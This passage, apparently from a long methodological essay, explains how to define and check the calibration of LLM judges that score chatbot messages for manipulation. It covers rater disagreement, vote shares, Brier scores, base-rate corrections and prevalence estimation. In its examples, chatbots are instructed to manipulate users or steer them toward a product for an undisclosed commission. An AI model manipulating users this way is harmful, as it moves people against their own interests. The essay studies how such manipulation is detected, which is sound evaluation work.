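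The opposing view is that people disagree because some messages really are borderline. Eshuijs and colleagues, citing Barbara Plank's work on variation in human labels, suggest that this explains some of the disagreement among their raters. They note that researchers increasingly treat such disagreement as "signal rather than noise". If manipulation is a cluster concept, as Cohen thinks, we should expect competent people to disagree about borderline cases. A majority label would hide this disagreement, because it looks the same whether two out of three people agreed or all three did.

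Under majority voting, the same people can also be outvoted every time. Suppose that a third of readers have been victims of fraud and feel strongly pressured by urgent messages from a bank. If the other two thirds feel no pressure, a large panel will label every such message as harmless. Adding raters would make this result more certain, although the people most affected would still disagree with it.

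But keeping disagreement in the data doesn't make it informative. The near-chance agreement in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues could mean that the answers were ambiguous, that the raters were inattentive, or both. Three ratings per question are too few to tell reliably. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but anyone with poor data could give the same one.

Researchers could investigate why raters disagree by asking them to judge the same message again. If raters change their answers after a few weeks, much of the disagreement is noise. If they agree after learning a relevant fact, such as an undisclosed commission, the disagreement came from missing information. If raters share the same facts and definition of manipulation but each repeats their earlier answer, their disagreement probably reflects different thresholds or values, and averaging their ratings would hide a real division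 of opinion.

Both sides are therefore right about different kinds of disagreement. Researchers should correct careless answers and supply missing facts where they can, but they have less reason to remove the differences that remain. They should publish each rater's answer as well as the majority label. Others can then apply a different voting rule, look for groups who consistently dissent, or compare a judge's score with the share of raters who called a message manipulative.

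## What a probability of manipulation would be a probability of

Comparing a judge's score with the share of raters who object to a message is a fair test only if the score is a prediction of that share. A forecaster's 80% chance of rain refers to an event anyone can observe, but "this message is 80% likely to be manipulative" doesn't specify one. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found the same ambiguity in researchers' explanations of calibration. According to one explanation they quote, an event with a predicted probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. That event could be a person choosing a certain label or the model's answer being correct.

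### Six readings of "80% manipulative"

| What the 80% could mean | What would verify it |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen rater would call the message manipulative | Labels from a random sample of a stated population |
| The majority of a panel would call it manipulative | Votes from panels of a stated size |
| An expert applying a fixed definition would call it manipulative | Labels from experts who have the definition and the facts it depends on |
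| The system has a hidden aim | Its instructions, commercial records, or tests that change the suspected aim |
| The reader will be moved against their own interests | A randomised trial with an agreed measure of those interests |
| The message is 80% of the way up a scale of severity | Agreed examples for points on the scale |

Researchers often interpret toxicity scores as predictions about a random rater. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), which used Perspective API, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would perceive a comment as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), which compared scores with people's ratings, gives reason to doubt this. Higher-scoring comments were more often toxic, but only about half of those in the highest score band were. The test was fairly strict,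 since a comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse. But that strictness doesn't explain why "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83 when every rater found it not at all toxic.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes two features of the service that make its toxicity scores hard to interpret. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, scaled the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Jigsaw's public definition also required a toxic comment to meet two conditions, being rude or unreasonable and being likely to make people leave a discussion, while its instructions to raters required only one. Anyone who relied on the public definition was therefore mistaken about what the scores were a probability of.

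A prediction about a random rater also has to specify the population. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, used a dataset of possibly ironic texts in which the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of items. Small panels would produce some of these differences by chance, but a score for "people in general" could still be wrong for both groups. The prediction also has to specify what raters know. If 10% of people who see only message B call it manipulative, and 80% of people who also see the commission agreement do, both figures are correct probabilities, but of different events.

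A fixed definition stops raters from applying their own ideas of manipulation, but experts can still make mistakes. Suppose an expert recognises 90% of the messages that meet the definition and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If a judge gives each message in a group a score of 80%, and 80% of them meet the definition, the expert will flag 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The judge will look overconfident because of the expert's errors.

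*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a correction for evaluators who know the human error rates. In this example, it gives (0.74 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), which is 0.8 again. The correction assumes that the expert and the judge make their mistakes independently. This is doubtful for message B, because if neither has seen the commission agreement, they will probably make the same mistake.

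A vote can't settle whether the system has a hidden aim, because that is a fact about the system. The correct probability depends partly on how common such aims are. If honest assistants and assistants working for a commission would send message B equally often, the wording is no evidence either way, and the probability is the share of assistants in that market that work for a commission. An evaluator who finds the commission agreement should raise the probability sharply, even though the message hasn't changed.

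An 80% chance of moving the reader against their own interests would be extraordinary. Even the manipulative adviser in the emotional scenarios that Sabour and colleagues tested changed the outcome in only about 30% of cases, assuming that it steered nobody away from a harmful option. A score of 80% could therefore be reasonable as the probability that this adviser had a hidden aim, but far too high as the probability that it would harm a given user. Article 5 of the AI Act would require a third probability, because it covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

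A score can also express severity, as CogManip's scores do. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between severity and probability with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter may give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, even though the second is arguably more severe. Google's service for businesses reports both. In one example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43.

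A severity score of 0.8 can't be calibrated the way a weather forecast can, because it doesn't refer to anything that should happen 80% of the time. Evaluators could instead agree on example messages for several points on the scale, or ask raters which of two messages is worse and check whether the scores give the same order.

### How panel size changes the answer

Even if everyone agrees on the population and the definition, the correct probability depends on how many people vote. Suppose 60% of a population would call a message manipulative, and evaluators choose raters from it at random. The probability that a single rater says yes is 0.60. For a panel of five, a majority means three, four or five yes votes, so the probability is:

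10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

For a panel of 101, the same calculation gives about 0.98. The larger panel makes the verdict more predictable but doesn't make the message more manipulative, and 40% of the population would still disagree with the verdict. One judge could therefore correctly give this message 60% and another 98%.

The calculation also works in reverse, from the score to the share of people who find a message manipulative. Suppose a message is correctly scored at 80%. If the score is the probability that a single rater finds the message manipulative, then 80% of people find it manipulative. If it is the probability that a majority of five raters do, the share is about 67%. For a majority of 101 raters, it is only about 54%. A moderator who sees "80%" without the panel size can't tell whether a large majority of people find the message manipulative or only slightly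 more than half.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once evaluators have chosen an event, they can define calibration exactly. Let S be the judge's score for a message, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The judge is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

In words, the event happens for a fraction s of the messages that receive the score s. Few messages receive exactly the same score, so researchers usually group similar scores into bins and measure the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of the event in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of messages in each bin.

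This error can be zero for a judge that is no use to anyone, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, avoids this problem by comparing every forecast with its own outcome. For N messages with scores sᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect judge scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If the judge uses only a few distinct scores, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

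Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let nₖ be the number of messages that receive the score sₖ, oₖ the fraction of those messages that are positive, and o the fraction of all messages that are positive.

- Reliability is (1/N) Σ nₖ(sₖ − oₖ)². It measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)². It measures how well the judge separates messages with different chances of being positive, so higher is better.
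- Uncertainty is o(1 − o). It depends only on the messages, and no judge can change it.

Suppose 30 of 100 messages are positive. One judge gives every message a score of 0.3. Another gives 0.9 to 25 messages, of which 20 are positive, and 0.1 to the other 75, of which 10 are positive.

| | Always 0.3 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.003 |
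| Resolution | 0 | 0.083 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The constant judge is perfectly calibrated. The other is slightly off, because 80% of the messages it scored at 0.9 and about 13% of those it scored at 0.1 were positive. Its Brier score is still much better, because its scores single out 25 messages that deserve attention. Replacing its two scores with the observed frequencies would make it perfectly calibrated but would only lower its Brier score from 0.130 to about 0.127. A developer who compared these judges by calibration error alone would choose the constant one, which is useless because it gives every message the same score.

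### Majority labels and vote shares

Both measures treat the outcome as settled, which is a problem when the outcome is a majority vote on a question that divides people. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a hypothetical judge that predicts the split of votes exactly. If the question is manipulation, that judge assigns 0.6 to every message that 60% of raters call manipulative. The majority label for each of these messages is "manipulative", so the observed frequency is 100% and the calibration error is 0.4. The judge could remove the error only by assigning 1, which would hide the disagreement.

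Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A judge that knew people's opinions perfectly and reported the vote shares had an expected calibration error of 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier had a lower error of 0.14, and a standard adjustment reduced this to 0.03.

Collecting more messages doesn't help. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proves that converting probabilities to yes-or-no labels at a threshold, as a majority vote does, can leave an error that doesn't shrink however many examples are added. In one simulation, a model that gave the exact probabilities had an error of about 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 examples. Labels from individual raters don't have this problem. If 60% of people would call each message in a large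 set manipulative, and evaluators ask one random rater about each message, about 60% of the answers will be yes.

This is a strong argument against using majority labels to test a score that predicts individual opinions. It is a weaker argument against majority labels in general, because the imaginary judge answered a question about individual raters but was marked down as if the question had been about the majority. A platform that has promised to remove whatever most of its users find manipulative has good reason to want a score of 98% for the message in the panel example, although such a score barely distinguishes a 60% majority from a unanimous one.

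The choice of standard can also affect which judge a developer chooses. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) covers items that have several acceptable ratings. The judge chosen using the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that accounted for multiple acceptable ratings.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the judge's prediction with the vote share for each item. For a yes-or-no label, the error is the gap between the two, so a score of 0.7 for a message with a vote share of 0.6 is off by 0.1. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to two messages, one with a vote share of 0.2 and the other with a vote share of 1. The average vote share is 0.6, so the judge looks calibrated, but it is off by 0.4 on each message. Leznik's own measure, which averages vote shares within each bin, would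 not detect these errors. However, checking each message requires many labels per message to estimate its vote share.

Matching vote shares still leaves an ambiguity that Baan and colleagues raised in 2024. A score of 0.5 could mean that the judge predicts an even split of opinion, or that it lacks the information to predict what people will think. Adding more raters could supply that information, but it would not remove a real division of opinion.

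Asking the judge how sure it is doesn't seem to help. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra predict how ChaosNLI's annotators had voted. Its errors were about three times as large as chance variation between groups of annotators would explain, yet its stated confidence averaged more than 90 out of 100. In another test, the model predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 when the descriptions gave no information about the dice and 15 when they gave nearly all it needed.

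Lail instead estimated the judge's ignorance from existing human labels and used the estimate to choose which ChaosNLI items to send for more labels. This removed 83% more error than choosing the items with the most evenly spread predictions. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the benefit of the more elaborate method is unproven.

### Predicting how raters will divide

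In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, an early attempt to use vote shares, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained one model on majority labels and another to estimate how a crowd would vote. The system declined to answer when the two models disagreed too much about an item. On a small ChaosNLI test, it could answer 36% of the items at 90% accuracy, compared with 8% for a system using the first model's confidence. For hate speech, it did about as well as existing methods on familiar data and better on three other datasets, though Khurana and colleagues reported the versions that worked best on each dataset.

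Crowd-Calibrator used vote shares to decide when to answer, but majority labels still determined whether an answer was correct. It also needed about 100 labels per item for the ChaosNLI task. No hate speech dataset had that many, so Khurana and colleagues trained small models to imitate individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 items.

Bisharat and colleagues tested vote shares more directly in November 2026. Their main dataset contains 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators considered cyberbullying. The annotators' written instructions included an example for each level of severity, yet all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

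The researchers started with a model trained on majority labels and measured how closely its probabilities for "mild", "moderate" and "severe" matched the annotators' votes. They used a version of the Brier score that compares predictions with vote shares, so the values aren't comparable with those in the worked example.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 |
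| With an adjustment fitted to the vote shares | 0.144 |
| Retrained on the vote shares, then adjusted | 0.137 |
| Estimated best possible score | 0.069 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a probability of 80% into 67%. This alone removed about half of the avoidable error, because the original model was badly overconfident. The best possible score is above zero, because even perfect knowledge of the whole population's opinion wouldn't exactly predict a sample of five votes.

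Standard accuracy measures showed almost none of this improvement. The adjustment fitted to the vote shares halved the Brier score, but the model's F1 score, which measures how well it identifies the majority label, barely changed, going from 0.685 to 0.682.

One vote per comment worked as well as five for fitting the adjustment, because the adjustment has only 12 parameters and Bisharat and colleagues fitted them to the whole dataset. If this holds for manipulation, developers could correct a judge's scores using datasets with a single label per message. They would still need several labels per message to check how well the corrected scores match the vote shares.

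The results carried over only partly to two other datasets, one on irony and one on abuse directed at chatbots. Temperature scaling again produced most of the improvement, but the adjustment fitted to the vote shares added nothing further. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. On the cyberbullying data, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between predictions and vote shares by about 17%, much less than the fall in the Brier score, which gives extra weight to large errors. In the 2022 study by Baan and colleagues, the same technique reduced the average gap by about 15%, so the two studies' results are closer than they first appear.

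Better predictions on average didn't help the model recognise which comments would divide people. Given one contested comment and one clear one, the model was less certain about the contested one only 54% of the time. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports a somewhat more encouraging result on one of its datasets, where annotators agreed more when language models concentrated their probability on a single label. The pattern was clear for only two of the three models. A moderator therefore shouldn't assume that a score near 50% identifies a controversial message.

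The cyberbullying study is a good model for a study of manipulation, but manipulation is probably harder to judge. The cyberbullying annotators saw the conversation around each comment, which usually contains much of what they need to judge an insult. Message B's readers lack the fact that would settle whether it is manipulative, and fitting a judge to their votes wouldn't supply that fact.

### One number or a profile

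A sceptic could conclude that nobody should publish a probability of manipulation. Evaluators could instead report separate measures, such as the manipulative cues in a message, its effect on readers and any evidence of a hidden aim. Akbulut and colleagues recommend studying propensity and efficacy separately because one didn't consistently predict the other. To combine the two, someone would have to decide how many guilt appeals are as bad as a given shift in belief, which no experiment can settle.

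The three test messages are a good reason to report a profile instead of a single score. Averaging each message's cues, effects and hidden aims could give all three the same score, even though they call for different responses. A platform might block message A, require the seller to disclose the commission in message B, and deliver message C as quickly as possible. A user reading message B would also learn more from "this assistant earns a commission on the Brook" than from "80% manipulative".

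One argument for using a probability is that a platform must eventually decide whether to block a message, and this requires a threshold. A calibrated probability provides a principled way to choose one. If F is the harm from wrongly blocking an honest message and M is the harm from letting a manipulative one through, blocking is the better choice when the probability of manipulation is above F / (F + M). If a wrongful block is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%. If letting a manipulative message through is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%. Separate scores on different scales don't lead to such a simple rule.

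People may also reduce a profile to one number, even if its designers didn't intend that. Perspective returned six scores, including scores for threats and insults. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers who used it typically kept only the overall toxicity score and turned it into a yes-or-no label, using a threshold they chose for the study and often didn't report.

A platform can use a rule to decide which messages to block without a single score. Google, for example, lets business customers block a response if either the probability or the severity of harm reaches a chosen level. A platform could also block a message if its deadline is demonstrably false, or if the assistant's recommendations vary with its commissions. But each added test can wrongly flag more honest messages. If three independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of honest messages, at least one of them will flag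 about 14%.

A profile is therefore most useful for diagnosing a problem, while a probability is most useful when someone has to make the same decision thousands of times. A platform can use both if the probability refers to the event whose consequences it has weighed. A platform that cares about harm to readers can't simply apply its 80% threshold to vote shares, because a message that 80% of people dislike may harm almost nobody. If it applied the same threshold to the probability of moving a reader against their interests, it would probably block nothing, since even the manipulative adviser in the emotional scenarios would score only about 30%.

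## How calibration against human judgements could be checked

A platform that blocks messages when the judge gives a probability of 80% relies on that probability being accurate. A research team could check this with a large collection of chatbot messages and several thousand paid ratings. The easiest event to test is an individual rater's answer, because a single reply shows whether it happened.

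### Fixing the event

The team first writes out the event in full, such as "A randomly chosen UK adult who uses chatbots, having read our definition and the conversation up to this point, will label this message manipulative." It then gives the judge the same definition and text and asks for the probability of that event.

Raters' answers will depend on what they know, so the team randomly assigns each rater to one of two versions of the task. In the text-only version, raters see only the conversation. In the informed version, they also see relevant facts, such as who earns a commission and what the alternatives cost. The team needs to plot the results for each version separately.

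The team then registers its plan publicly before collecting any labels. The plan specifies the exact judge model and its instructions, the rules for excluding careless raters, how the team will group the scores, and what result will count as a pass. Otherwise the team could try several analyses and report the most flattering one.

### Choosing messages and raters

Messages from real use matter most, because they are what a platform has to judge. The team could ask chatbot users to donate conversations, although people will probably hold back the most private ones. The team also needs messages from models it has instructed to manipulate, because manipulation may be rare in the donated conversations, and because the team can give informed raters the full facts only when it knows the model's instructions.

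Srivastav and colleagues used induced examples partly because researchers can't control how often each kind of manipulation appears with ordinary prompts. But their examples were overt, and a judge that handles those well may still miss subtle steering. The team should therefore plot real and induced messages separately. A combined plot would depend on how many of each it included.

High scores may be rare in real use. If one message in 1,000 scores between 80% and 90%, a random sample of 4,000 will contain about four such messages. To get more, the team can have the judge score several hundred thousand messages, then randomly draw an equal number from each score range. Picking messages because they look interesting would bias the plot, but picking them by score doesn't, because calibration concerns how often the event happens among messages with a given score.

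None of the test messages should appear in the judge's training data, instructions or worked examples. Messages from the same conversation must not be split between the test set and that material. Bisharat and colleagues kept all the comments on an Instagram post together, so they never tested a model on a thread it had learned from. For chatbots, the team should also keep together all the replies produced under the same system prompt, since some may be nearly identical.

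The raters should come from the population named in the event, which a convenient pool of online workers may not represent. A panel of experts can label a subset of the messages using the same definition and all the available facts. Their answers should also be plotted separately, since professors and laypeople agreed no better than chance on Google DeepMind's hardest examples.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

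Most studies make raters choose between yes and no. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue that this loses information when a rater finds both answers reasonable. Suppose 50% of raters think message A is clearly manipulative, 20% think it clearly isn't, and 30% think either label is defensible. If they have to choose, the share who say yes could range from 50% to 80%, depending on how the last group answers. An LLM judge that settles such cases differently from people will seem to disagree with them even if it rates the same labels as reasonable.

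Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sizes of the three groups can't be determined from forced answers alone. They prefer to add a "Maybe" option and instruct raters to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Alternatively, raters can select every label they think could apply. Researchers who already have forced answers can collect both kinds of answer for a small subset and use these to estimate how undecided raters choose. In the tests, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete information.

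These tests covered 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. Choosing a judge by forced answers led to a loss of up to 31%, according to the final conference version. For toxicity, the best judge by the new standard ranked second to last by the usual one. The human datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers had to assume various rates at which people would have accepted the other label. The results therefore show how serious the problem could be, but not how serious it is among real raters.

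The method applies to fixed options rather than a continuous score, but it can still help define what a probability refers to. A judge could give message A a 50% chance of a "yes" and an 80% chance of a "yes" or "maybe". A platform that blocks only clear cases would use the 50%, while a more cautious one might use the 80%. A "maybe" option also lets careless raters avoid deciding, so the team should include a few messages with obvious answers to check that raters are paying attention.

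### How many labels the plot needs

To draw the plot, the team sorts the scores into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The horizontal axis shows the average score in each band, and the vertical axis shows the percentage of raters who said yes. A well-calibrated judge's points lie close to the diagonal. If the judge is overconfident, points for high scores fall below the diagonal and points for low scores lie above it.

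Some points will miss the diagonal by chance. If a fraction p of the population would say yes to a message, and n independent raters judge it, the standard error of their vote share is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is near one half, this is about 0.22 with 5 raters, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. Five raters therefore give a poor estimate of how people divide over a particular message. Even a judge that correctly predicted an even split in the population would differ from the votes of five raters by about 19 percentage points on average.

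The team doesn't need a precise vote share for every message to check calibration. It can ask one rater about each message and average the answers within a band. A 95% error bar extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the number of labels needed to keep it within 5 points is:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Ten bands therefore need about 3,850 labels, assuming the worst case, in which half of the answers in each band are yes. A band in which 80% of the answers are yes needs only about 250.

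The calculation assumes that the labels are independent, but if one strict rater labels many messages in a band, that rater's strictness affects all of them. The team then has to multiply the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels from each rater in the band and ρ is the correlation between one rater's labels. If ρ is 0.1 and each rater labels 20 messages in the same band, the band needs about 1,120 labels. If those 20 messages are spread evenly over the ten bands, each band needs only about 424. The same formula applies when several raters label one message, so labelling a new message usually adds more information than relabelling an old one.

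There is still a good reason to get two opinions on some messages. Scores that are too high for some messages and too low for others can cancel out in a band's average, and two raters per message are enough to detect this. If s is the score, and y₁ and y₂ are the two answers (1 for yes and 0 for no), the team averages this product over the messages:

(s − y₁)(s − y₂)

Because the raters answer independently, the average estimates the squared gap between the score and the true vote share. If every score were off by 40 points, the average would be about 0.4² = 0.16 instead of 0. This estimates the overall size of the errors without the 100 or so labels per item that Khurana and colleagues used to learn how a crowd divides, but it doesn't show which messages have the wrong scores.

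A judge should pass only if every error bar, widened to allow for ten comparisons, lies entirely within 10 points of the diagonal. If every bar instead had to touch the diagonal, a perfectly calibrated judge would fail about 40% of the time, because each of the ten bars has a 5% chance of missing. Almost any judge would also pass in a tiny study, because the error bars would be so wide. Under the 10-point rule, the team would need up to about 800 labels per band to give a perfectly calibrated judge a 95% chance of passing.

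### Moving to a setting where manipulation is rarer

A judge that passes in one setting may need correcting in another. Suppose the team calibrates a judge on replies like those from the model that Google DeepMind told to manipulate, 30.3% of which contained a manipulative cue. The team then wants to use the judge on replies from the version given only a covert goal, 8.8% of which contained one. These rates came from an LLM judge, but this example treats them as the true rates.

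The correction uses odds, as in the film-dialogue example. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is positive, given its score, are the odds before seeing the score multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common the score is among positive messages than among negative ones. A calibrated score of 80% means odds of 4, so where 30.3% of messages are positive, the likelihood ratio is:

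4 / (0.303/0.697) ≈ 9.2

If the wording of positive messages and of negative messages is otherwise unchanged, the ratio stays the same. Where 8.8% of messages are positive, the new odds are:

9.2 × (0.088/0.912) ≈ 0.89

Converting back gives 0.89/1.89, or about 47%. Where only 1% of messages are positive, the same calculation gives about 9%. In general:

new odds = odds from the score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

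| Calibrated score where 30.3% are positive | Where 8.8% are positive | Where 1% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 47% | 9% |
| 95% | 81% | 31% |

Errors in the original score carry over to the corrected values. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error stays the same size in log odds, although it may grow or shrink as a probability. For example, if the correct score in the first setting was 70% instead of 80%, the corrected values should be 34% and 5% instead of 47% and 9%.

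Yes-or-no flags become less reliable in the same way. Srivastav and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for. At its average error rates, about 90% of its flags would be correct if half of the replies were positive, but only about 8% would be correct if 1% of the replies were positive.

#### Why the correction may be wrong

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of positive and negative messages change but the kinds of messages within each group do not. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this from covariate shift, in which the mix of messages changes but the probability that any particular message is positive does not. Under covariate shift, a judge that already gave every message its correct probability would need no correction, and applying one would make its scores worse.

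Label shift is doubtful even in the Google DeepMind example. The base rate fell because the researchers changed the model's instructions, telling it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The remaining positive replies may well be milder and harder to tell from honest ones. If a score of 80% were only three times as common among the new positives as among the new negatives, the correct probability would be 22%, not 47%.

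The negative messages would also differ in real use. Public policy debates contain few fraud warnings from banks, so calibrating a judge on those debates barely tests whether it would misjudge a message like C.

*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes a way to detect some cases where the label shift assumption fails. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive message scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Under label shift, AUC is the same in both settings, so a clear difference rules the assumption out, although equal values don't prove it. The check also requires human labels from the new setting, and with enough of those the team could test calibration there directly. The correction is therefore most useful as a provisional estimate, or as a warning that an uncorrected 80% may be far too high.

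### New topics, countries, languages and models

The team should test a judge on topics that were not used to develop it. For example, they might write the judge's instructions using conversations about politics and investing, then test the judge on health and shopping. Srivastav and colleagues ran a similar test on simple trained classifiers. For several kinds of manipulation, F1 fell below 0.15 (1 is perfect) when the same behaviour appeared in an unfamiliar context. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. LLM judges may do better, but Akbulut and colleagues were right to limit their cue counts to public policy, the only subject on which they had validated their judge.

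If a judge is well calibrated for English messages and UK raters but not for Hindi messages and Indian raters, the cause could be the language or the raters. To separate the two, the team could show the same English messages to raters in both countries, and randomly give some bilingual raters in India a Hindi translation instead. If UK and Indian raters rated the English text differently, that would suggest the raters are the cause. If the bilingual raters rated the two versions differently, that would suggest the cause is the translation or the way wording works in Hindi. Bilingual people may not be typical of either country, so the study would still need raters who speak only Hindi.

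Better training may not resolve disagreements between populations. In the irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used, a model trained on the full spread of labels fitted both men's and women's answers slightly better than one trained on majority labels and then adjusted. But it still fitted women's answers less well than men's, by about the same margin. A platform with users in several countries may therefore need a separate score for each country.

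A judge tested on one chatbot may not work equally well on its replacement, so developers should check it again. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges that marked other models' exam answers as correct or incorrect. The paper measured each judge's quality with Youden's J, which is the fraction of correct answers the judge accepts, plus the fraction of incorrect answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. When Gemma 4 31B marked maths answers, its J was 0.67 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.64 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In biology, it was 0.53 for Qwen's answers and only 0.18 for Gemma's. Judging manipulation is a different task, but a judge's accuracy could also vary between chatbots there.

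### Recalibration and its limits

If the scores miss the diagonal in a regular way, the team may be able to correct them without retraining the judge. A common method changes the log odds of every score using two numbers, a and b:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

A value of b between 0 and 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 50%, as temperature scaling does. Changing a moves all the scores up or down. The base-rate correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. When the base rate changes from 30.3% to 8.8%, a is about −1.5.

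The team should estimate these numbers from one set of labels and test the corrected scores on another. Otherwise the correction will partly fit chance patterns in the first set and look more accurate than it is. The team also has to repeat the test whenever someone changes the judge's model or instructions, since either change could alter the scores.

Recalibration can't separate messages that have the same score. Suppose a judge gives a score of 80% both to messages with false deadlines, like message A, and to accurate fraud warnings, like message C. If 95% of raters object to the first kind and 25% to the second, and the two are equally common, recalibration will move both scores to 60%. The scores will then be calibrated on average but far too high for the warnings. Plotting each kind of message separately would reveal this, but each plot needs its own labels.

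### Correcting an estimated rate

Developers often want to know how common manipulation is, rather than the probability for one message. The percentage of replies that a judge flags is usually a biased estimate, even with a fairly accurate judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

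true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the fraction of positive replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the fraction of negative replies that it does not flag. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is Youden's J. Researchers estimate both fractions from replies that people have also labelled.

Suppose a judge flags 8.8% of replies and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. These error rates are invented, but they describe a good judge. The corrected rate is (0.088 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 4.5%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms. If the same judge flags 30.3% of replies in another condition, the corrected rate there is 29.8%, which is almost the same. After correction, manipulation is 6.7 times as common in the second condition as in the first, rather than 3.4 times.

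When manipulation is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. For the first condition, the corrected rate would be 6.7% if specificity were 97% instead of 95%, and 1% if it were 92%.

#### Whether the judge saves any labels

The human labels needed for the correction could also be used to estimate the rate directly. Suppose people label a random sample of 1,100 replies, and the judge scores a much larger number. The correction formula gives a rate of about 4.5%, with a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Counting only the human labels gives a margin of about 1.2 points. Using the judge makes the estimate less precise because errors in its measured specificity add more uncertainty than the thousands of extra replies remove.

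Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than any of the corrected judges. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to being worth using than weaker judges did, and GPT-4.1-mini was worth using on an easier benchmark. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that running the judge on more replies reduces the uncertainty in the flagged rate but not in the judge's error rates, so it doesn't solve the problem.

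Prediction-powered inference uses the judge more cautiously. It starts with the rate in the human labels and adjusts it if the judge flagged a different percentage of the labelled sample than of the full collection:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in full collection − flagged rate in labelled sample)

The best weight λ depends on how closely the judge's answers follow the human labels, and in this example it is about 0.45. If the judge flagged 9.8% of the sample but 8.8% of the full collection, the sample probably contained slightly too much manipulation, so the method lowers the estimate by 0.45 points. With 1,100 labels, the margin falls to about 1 point, which is smaller than with either alternative. Fiedler also found that a version of this method was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when judges were poor.

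Its disadvantage is that the labelled sample has to come from the setting being measured. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse labels from a setting with a different base rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This could save a developer a great deal of labelling, but in one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for two models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. A developer that wants to show that a new chatbot manipulates people less than the old one should therefore label fresh samples from both.

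### What a pass would establish

A judge that passed could predict how often people like these raters, given the same definition and amount of context, would call such messages manipulative. A developer could then estimate how users would react to a new chatbot without running a survey each time, and a platform could set a threshold based on how many readers it expects to object.

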